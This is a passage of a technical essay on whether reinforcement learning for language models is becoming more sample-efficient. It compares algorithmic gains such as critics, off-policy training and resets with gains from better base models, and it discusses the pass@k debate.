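where θ is the current set of weights and θ_initial the set before this training began. With α at 0.8, for instance, each reset undoes a fifth of the change so far. Together with a changing mix of old and new data, this allowed three to five passes over each batch and improved results on mathematics and general reasoning. The experiments used preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, so they don't show that resets would help GRPO.

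*RLEP* (2025) restarts RL from the beginning but mixes in good answers from a finished run, which speeds up the second attempt. Khatri and colleagues also list policy resetting among the measures that kept ProRL, an earlier long RL run, stable. All of these methods keep the prior and discard only some of what RL has added. Discarding it loses little if RL changes the model very little, but a model trained on each rollout only once or twice may not need resets.

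### Larger networks and search

BBF improved with a larger network, although two hours of play is usually too little data to train one. Pretraining solves this problem because text supplies enough data to train a network far larger than any game agent's.

Khatri and colleagues found that Llama 4 Scout, which uses 17 billion weights per token, surpassed the final performance of an 8-billion-weight model with one-sixth of the smaller model's RL compute. Each Scout token takes more compute to produce, so Scout probably needed less than one-sixth as many rollouts. The two models also differ in design and pretraining, so size may not explain the whole difference. Either way, labs get this benefit by pretraining a better model, not by changing the RL algorithm, so a forecaster who counts base-model progress separately should not count it again.

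Game agents such as EfficientZero use a learned model of the game to search for better moves than the policy would choose alone. In mathematics, a language model doesn't need a learned model to predict the result of an action, because each token is added to the text, but it does need a way to choose which of a huge number of continuations to explore. If a critic picks the best of eight continuations only 20% of the time, a search that relies on it will often explore the wrong continuations.

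Developers can avoid the critic by completing a partial answer several times and counting the successes. But testing 10 points in an answer with 8 completions each adds 80 partial rollouts. Shan and colleagues list several methods of this kind and note that they take a lot of compute. Khatri and colleagues point out that DeepSeek trained R1 without tree search. A reasoning model can also try an approach, detect a mistake and go back within a single answer, which gives it some of the benefit of search without a separate algorithm.

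Search should be more useful for agents in unfamiliar environments, where the results of actions are uncertain. PriorZero's results in text adventures suggest this, but its language model had only 3 billion weights. Better critics could also make search more useful, so recipes that now omit it may later include it.

### Bias and variance

One sceptical account explains why game techniques might generally do worse than plain policy gradients on a pretrained model. It concerns two kinds of error in an update. Variance is random error, which shrinks as the batch grows. Bias is a consistent push in the wrong direction, which stays the same however large the batch is. For an update averaged over N rollouts,

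mean squared error = bias² + variance / N

Suppose a plain method has no bias and a per-rollout variance of 100, while a method that uses old data and a rough critic has a bias of 1 and a per-rollout variance of 10. With 10 rollouts, the plain method's mean squared error is 10 and the other's is 2. With 1,000 rollouts, the errors are 0.1 and 1.01. The plain method is better with more than 90 rollouts.

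According to this account, an agent that starts from random weights learns from so little information that noise is its main problem. Its policy is also so crude that an update in a slightly wrong direction usually still improves it. A pretrained model is already finely tuned, so nearly any consistent error in the direction of its updates makes it worse. Labs have the compute to reduce noise with large batches, so they should avoid techniques that add bias.

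Some evidence supports the claim that the older tools do worse. Naive replay did harm in Tian and colleagues' experiments, and tiny numerical differences between the software that generates the answers and the software that trains the model can destabilise training. But the claim is out of date at least for critics, which have now beaten GRPO variants in several comparisons.

The critics' success is less damaging to the explanation itself. Subtracting a baseline that depends only on the text so far adds no bias, even if the baseline is inaccurate, because next-token probabilities sum to 1 and the baseline's effects therefore cancel on average. Bias enters only when λ is below 1. The successful recipes keep λ very close to 1, so the critic adds little bias, which may be part of why they work. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) offers another diagnosis, attributing the instability of earlier critics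 to the way the policy was updated. It reports that the instability recedes when each update is small and low in variance. In the paper, a policy trained with a frozen critic as its only reward briefly did better than one trained on real rewards, then lost the gain.

Stale data is a harder case for the sceptics. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, trained models on answers written by a copy up to 400 updates old. The probability ratios with which GRPO corrects for old answers become extreme as the two copies drift apart. Their method, OAPL, drops the ratios and trains the new policy π to satisfy

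β · ln( π(y) / π_old(y) ) = r(y) − V*

for each answer y, where π_old is the copy that wrote it, r is the reward and β controls how far the policy may move. V* is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over the group. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right, with a reward of 1, and β is 1. V* is then about 0.36. The equation asks the model to make each right answer about 1.9 times as likely and each wrong one about 0.7 times as likely, which raises the pass rate from 25% to about 48%. This target is correct for old answers as well as new ones, because it is defined relative to the copy that wrote them.

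OAPL beat a GRPO baseline on three mathematics competitions. It also matched DeepCoder, a public coding model trained with GRPO, using about a third as many generated answers. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (2026) notes that large RL runs already train on somewhat outdated answers, and finds that training can work without the ratios. The sensitivity to old data therefore seems to come largely from how GRPO corrects for that data, and a different objective can remove much of this sensitivity even in a finely tuned model.

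### What ScaleRL measured

The largest public study of RL methods for language models is ScaleRL, for which Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). They measured how often a model solved 1,000 held-out mathematics problems as training went on, and fitted the results with an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after compute C, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling the run approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1.7, for example, a model trained with four times C_mid has made about 91% of its total gain.

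The fit can predict long runs from shorter ones. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours followed the curve closely. Khatri and colleagues could therefore test whether a design choice raises the ceiling or only helps the model reach it sooner.

| Design choice | Effect on the ceiling | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
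| Computing the final token scores with 32-bit numbers | Rises from 0.52 to 0.61 | – |
| CISPO, a newer loss, instead of DAPO, a GRPO variant | Much higher in early tests, similar in the finished recipe | Faster |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Higher | Slower at first |
| Larger batches | Higher | Slower at first |
| Writing new answers continuously while training | About the same | Much faster |
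| How the algorithm scales advantages | About the same | Little change |
| 8 to 32 answers per problem, in a batch of fixed size | Almost none | Almost none |

Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a final recipe, then reversed one choice at a time. Most versions reached nearly the same performance ceiling and differed mainly in how quickly they reached it. Three identical runs gave ceilings within about 0.02 of one another, so smaller differences between versions mean little. Khatri and colleagues also warn that a method can look better in a short run and do worse in a long one.

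Dorner's measure depends on a fixed target score, which complicates any comparison with games when methods level off at different scores. If one method levels off at 0.52 and another at 0.61, the first never reaches 0.55, so the second's advantage at that score is infinite. At 0.40 the advantage may be small. No single doubling time covers both cases, so a forecaster has to specify the target score.

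### The size of the gains

Individual changes to the algorithm mostly bring modest savings. In the finished ScaleRL recipe, the steepness B is 2.01 with CISPO and 1.77 with DAPO. If both runs had the same starting point, ceiling and C_mid, DAPO would need about 16% more compute to reach 90% of its total gain. ECHO's prediction loss reduced the number of updates needed by about half at best.

OAPL's saving of about two-thirds of the generated answers is among the largest. It amounts to 1.6 doublings in sample efficiency over a model published the year before, which would be faster than the Atari trend. But it is one comparison on one programming benchmark, and researchers tend to report the comparisons that favour their own method. Multiplying savings from different papers can also overstate the combined saving, because two methods may remove the same waste. OAPL and replay, for example, both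 save generated answers by training longer on old ones.

It isn't clear how these figures compare with the leading labs' results. OpenAI released no details of how it trained o1, and frontier labs don't publish most of their measurements of RL efficiency. Even for GLM-5.2, the public comparison between the critic method and GRPO used a model with 30 billion weights, one twenty-fifth of GLM-5.2's size.

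## Whether better base models keep making RL cheaper

RL benefits from smarter base models as well as from better algorithms, as Greenblatt expected. Even if labs kept using GRPO unchanged, the number of rollouts needed to reach a given score could keep falling for as long as they kept improving pretraining.

The game record can't be used to predict sample-efficiency gains from better base models, even though the two trends would look alike on a chart. Dorner's agents all started from random weights, so none of their doublings in sample efficiency came from a better starting point. The right reference class for those gains is progress in pretraining.

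If the two kinds of gain are independent, their doublings add up. For example, if better algorithms alone doubled sample efficiency every 44 months and better base models alone doubled it every 18 months, together they would double it every 13 months, which is within Dorner's range for Atari. A forecaster who saw only the total might conclude that the analogy with games had held, but their forecast would be wrong as soon as progress in pretraining sped up or slowed down.

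### DeepSeek's large and small models

DeepSeek applied nearly the same RL recipe to two base models of very different sizes, its own V3 with 671 billion weights and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 32 billion. Each run took more than 5 million rollouts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives their scores on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, along with those of two models that had no RL and learned only by imitation:

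| Base model | Further training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | RL (this is R1-Zero) | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | RL | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Imitating R1 | 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | Imitating R1 | 55.5% |

After about the same number of rollouts, the larger model scored 31 points higher. Part of the lead may come from longer answers, since the larger model's score jumped when DeepSeek doubled its length limit late in training.

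DeepSeek's first attempts, with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. The models started to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. But size can't be the only factor, because a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics reached 22.3% after about 10,000 steps of RL, while the version Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions scored 7.9%.

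The last two rows of the table show distillation, in which a smaller model trains on the written answers of a stronger one. Training on about 800,000 examples from R1 improved the 32-billion-parameter model more than RL on 5 million of its own rollouts. Even the distilled 7-billion-parameter model beat the 32-billion-parameter model trained with RL. A lab can therefore run expensive RL once, on its best base model, and use distillation to pass much of the improvement to cheaper models. This makes each capable model cheaper to train, but it doesn't make RL more efficient, and the lab still needs RL to improve its best model.

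### Mid-training before RL

*OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2025) varied the prior while keeping model size fixed, first running one GRPO recipe on two 3-billion-parameter base models. Qwen2.5 improved substantially on easy and hard math tests. Llama 3.2 barely improved, and it got worse on GSM8K. Llama typically gave a final answer immediately, then repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

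The researchers then mid-trained Llama on 20 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and ran RL again. RL worked much better after mid-training on one carefully cleaned collection of pages, but another collection brought only marginal gains, and the model started repeating itself again.

In a longer experiment, Wang and colleagues started RL from checkpoints (saved copies of the model) taken after 20 billion, 70 billion and 100 billion tokens of mid-training. The last two scored about the same before RL, but the 100-billion-token checkpoint did better afterwards. A forecaster who judges base models by their benchmark scores can therefore miss differences in how much they will improve with RL.

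Their final recipe used 220 billion tokens, including examples of long written-out reasoning, and brought Llama level with Qwen2.5 after RL. The long examples helped but also destabilised RL, so the researchers had to raise the limit on answer length in stages.

Mid-training made each rollout more productive, but it took a lot of compute. At 2,048 rollouts per step, 400 steps of RL come to about 820,000 rollouts, or at most 6.7 billion tokens with a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer. Mid-training processed more than 30 times as many tokens. It saves compute overall only if the lab can reuse the mid-trained model for many RL runs, or if RL alone would have needed far more rollouts to reach the same performance.

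### Pretraining data and model size

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested how much pretraining RL needs. They pretrained a model with 1 billion weights on 50 billion tokens, many of them mathematical, and started RL from checkpoints along the way. After only 4 billion tokens, RL could raise accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%. But at checkpoints between 4 billion and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve, depending on the random seed.

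Rare rewards may explain such slow starts. In the simplified account of training in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), a weak model improves little at first because rewards are rare, then improves rapidly. A better prior should shorten this initial plateau.

On harder problems, the kind of pretraining data affected the gain from RL more than the size of the model did. Bansal and colleagues pretrained a second model, with 4 billion weights, on the same 50 billion tokens. It scored higher than the smaller model before and after RL but gained no more from RL. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to the smaller model's pretraining made its gain from RL substantially larger. A better base model may therefore start from a higher score without gaining more from RL.

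These runs continued until they stopped improving, so they show the performance RL can reach but not how quickly it gets there. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) also measured speed. They used chess, where even tiny models can learn something. They pretrained models on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then ran GRPO on puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

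For four model sizes, from 20 million to 680 million weights, they ran RL from checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining. Until scores levelled off, they rose roughly in line with the logarithm of RL compute:

R(C) = R_ref + B · log₁₀(C / C_ref)

R(C) is the share of puzzles solved in one attempt after RL compute C, R_ref is that share at a reference amount of compute C_ref, and B is the points gained each time compute grows tenfold. A lower pretraining loss predicted a higher R_ref, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99. More pretraining tokens predicted a higher B, with a correlation of 0.84, while model size had a weaker effect. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a language model with 1 billion weights, which they pretrained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text.

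Rearranging the chess formula gives the figure a forecaster needs, the compute required to reach a fixed score R*:

C = C_ref · 10^((R* − R_ref) / B)

In an invented example, one model scores 30% at the reference compute and gains 5 points per tenfold increase in compute, so it needs 100 times the reference compute to reach 40%. A model with more pretraining scores 33% and gains 6 points per tenfold increase, so it needs only about 15 times the reference compute. This small improvement in the base model reduces the RL compute needed to reach 40% by a factor of nearly 7, and the compute needed to reach 50% by a factor of nearly 15.

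Better base models can therefore keep making RL much more efficient. But B rises with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens, so each equal improvement in B requires multiplying the data by the same factor. If labs run short of good text, these efficiency gains will slow for a reason unrelated to RL.

### RL on ordinary text

Crediting some gains to the base model and others to RL assumes that pretraining and RL are separate stages. In 2025, two groups made them harder to separate by running RL on the kind of text normally used for next-token prediction.

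Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) call their version reinforcement pre-training. The model is given the beginning of a text, reasons in writing about what should come next, and then makes a prediction. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the text that follows, and 0 otherwise. GRPO compares eight such attempts at each position. A smaller model first filters out positions where the next token is easy to guess. Any document can supply problems for this kind of RL, so nobody has to write questions and answers.

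Despite the name, the experiment didn't start from scratch. It used a model with 14 billion weights that had already learned to reason by imitating R1, and the text came from 4,428 competition problems and their solutions. Dong and colleagues then gave each version of the model ordinary RL on questions with checkable answers:

| Earlier training on the competition text | Before ordinary RL | After ordinary RL |
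|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2% | 52.7% |
| Next-token prediction | 10.7% | 13.0% |
| Reinforcement pre-training | 56.3% | 58.3% |

Reinforcement pre-training gave the model a lead of 5.1 points before ordinary RL and 5.6 after it. The method therefore improved the starting point but hardly changed how much the later RL added. (The test had only 200 questions, so half a point is a single question.)

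In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) train a model with RL to predict a whole sentence, either the next one or one missing from the middle of a passage. A second model judges whether the prediction means the same as the original. This training raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on AIME 2024 from 20.6% to 27.2%. Ordinary RL on mathematics raised the same model's score to 27.6%, and sentence prediction followed by ordinary RL raised it to 29.9%. Ordinary RL added 2.7 points after sentence prediction, compared with 7.0 without it, so the two methods seem to teach the model much of the same thing.

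With these methods, a forecaster who counts only the rollouts in the last stage can overestimate gains in RL's sample efficiency, because the earlier stage uses rollouts too. Reinforcement pre-training used about 2 million, at 2,048 per step for 1,000 steps, to raise the starting score by 5 points. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes training on fixed text and on RL-generated text with one formula, which brings the stages closer still. If labs merge the two stages, only the total compute used for training will be a meaningful measure.

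### Whether the base model sets a limit

A strong prior could also hold RL back, leaving the model with nothing but a more reliable version of what it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a problem that the model solves with probability p,

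pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If RL taught models to solve new problems, the trained model should still beat its base model when both get many attempts.

Usually it didn't. The trained models won when k was small, but their base models caught up and overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts, in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The table shows a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights on 821 competition-level problems that it had not trained on:

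| GRPO steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

RL nearly tripled the score for a single attempt while slightly reducing the number of problems the model could solve at all. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 at least once. A version trained with RL solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The base model's higher count doesn't seem to come from lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read its correct answers to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and for 24 of them, at least one answer had valid reasoning.

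Distillation did raise pass@k well above the base model's, because the teacher supplied solutions the student would not have found. Yue and colleagues contrast RL on language models with Atari and Go, where agents that started from scratch kept improving without such a limit. They think the prior lets a language model find rewarded answers but also keeps it from exploring far enough to find new ones.

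### Replies to the pass@k test

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the result. Later in 2025, researchers at Nvidia tested this with ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles, with measures to keep its answers varied. The trained model beat its base model at high k on many tasks, including some where the base model failed every attempt. The gains were largest where the base model was weak, but on some mathematics tests the range of solvable problems still shrank.

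*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) suggests that some of the shrinkage comes from how people run RL. The study followed individual problems during training. Some that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but the model stopped solving others, so the total hid the gains. When the researchers trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's level. Training on easier problems could lower it. The results in the table above fit this explanation. Between steps 150 and 450, that model's pass@1 rose by 16 points on its training problems but only 3 on the test problems, so much of the later training was probably wasted on memorising.

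Bansal and colleagues attribute the earlier result to the imitation training that often comes before RL. In their experiments, RL raised both pass@1 and pass@32 without this training, but slightly lowered pass@32 when the model had first imitated worked solutions. This can't fully explain the earlier result, because Yue and colleagues also used models without an imitation stage for mathematics. The Qwen models may have seen many worked solutions in pretraining, which could have had a similar effect. A test with 32 attempts could also miss a reversal that appears only at 256.

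In the chess experiments, Shen and colleagues could check the probability of every move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes moved a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also made wrong moves more likely. For all but the smallest model, pass@16 stayed nearly flat during RL, and additional pretraining often raised it more than RL did.

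*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) takes the middle position that RL lets a model solve new problems by making familiar steps more reliable. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, it succeeds about once in 27,000 attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If RL on shorter problems raises the reliability of each step to 80%, the model succeeds about once in 87 attempts and has a 95% chance of at least one success in 256 (pass@256). The model can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach, although RL has taught it no new kind of step. These successes earn rewards, so RL can start improving the model on that problem directly.

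As of late 2026, there is good evidence that RL can train a model to solve problems that its base model does not solve in a few hundred attempts. But common recipes often fail to do this, and they can lose solutions that the base model had. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes protecting the model's ability to solve problems that the base model solves only occasionally, but says that solving new ones requires other methods, such as distillation, search, tools or a curriculum (an ordered sequence of problems). *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for a curriculum, since standard RL learns nothing from problems the model never solves. Most public experiments use small models, so the size of the effect at the leading labs is unknown.

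### What a limit would mean for better algorithms

If the base model did set a firm limit, better RL algorithms would still be useful for some time. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, and with each one the trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. An ideal algorithm could close that gap without teaching the model to solve any new problems. After that, more efficient RL would only save money, and further capability gains would depend on pretraining.

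If RL can keep extending what a model can do, doubling sample efficiency helps as much as doubling the supply of rollouts, and there is no fixed point at which further doublings stop helping. Progress in RL algorithms would then matter for capability much as it did in games.

The evidence best fits a limit that some RL algorithms can move, but not all. A method that finds and keeps rare solutions is worth more than one that only reaches the same score sooner, and these two goals can conflict. In *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise* (2026), adding random noise to the model's weights during rollout generation raised pass@k above standard GRPO's when k was large, but a basic version of the method did worse when k was small. A forecaster who measured efficiency only by the rollouts needed to reach a given pass@1 could conclude that the method was less efficient than GRPO.
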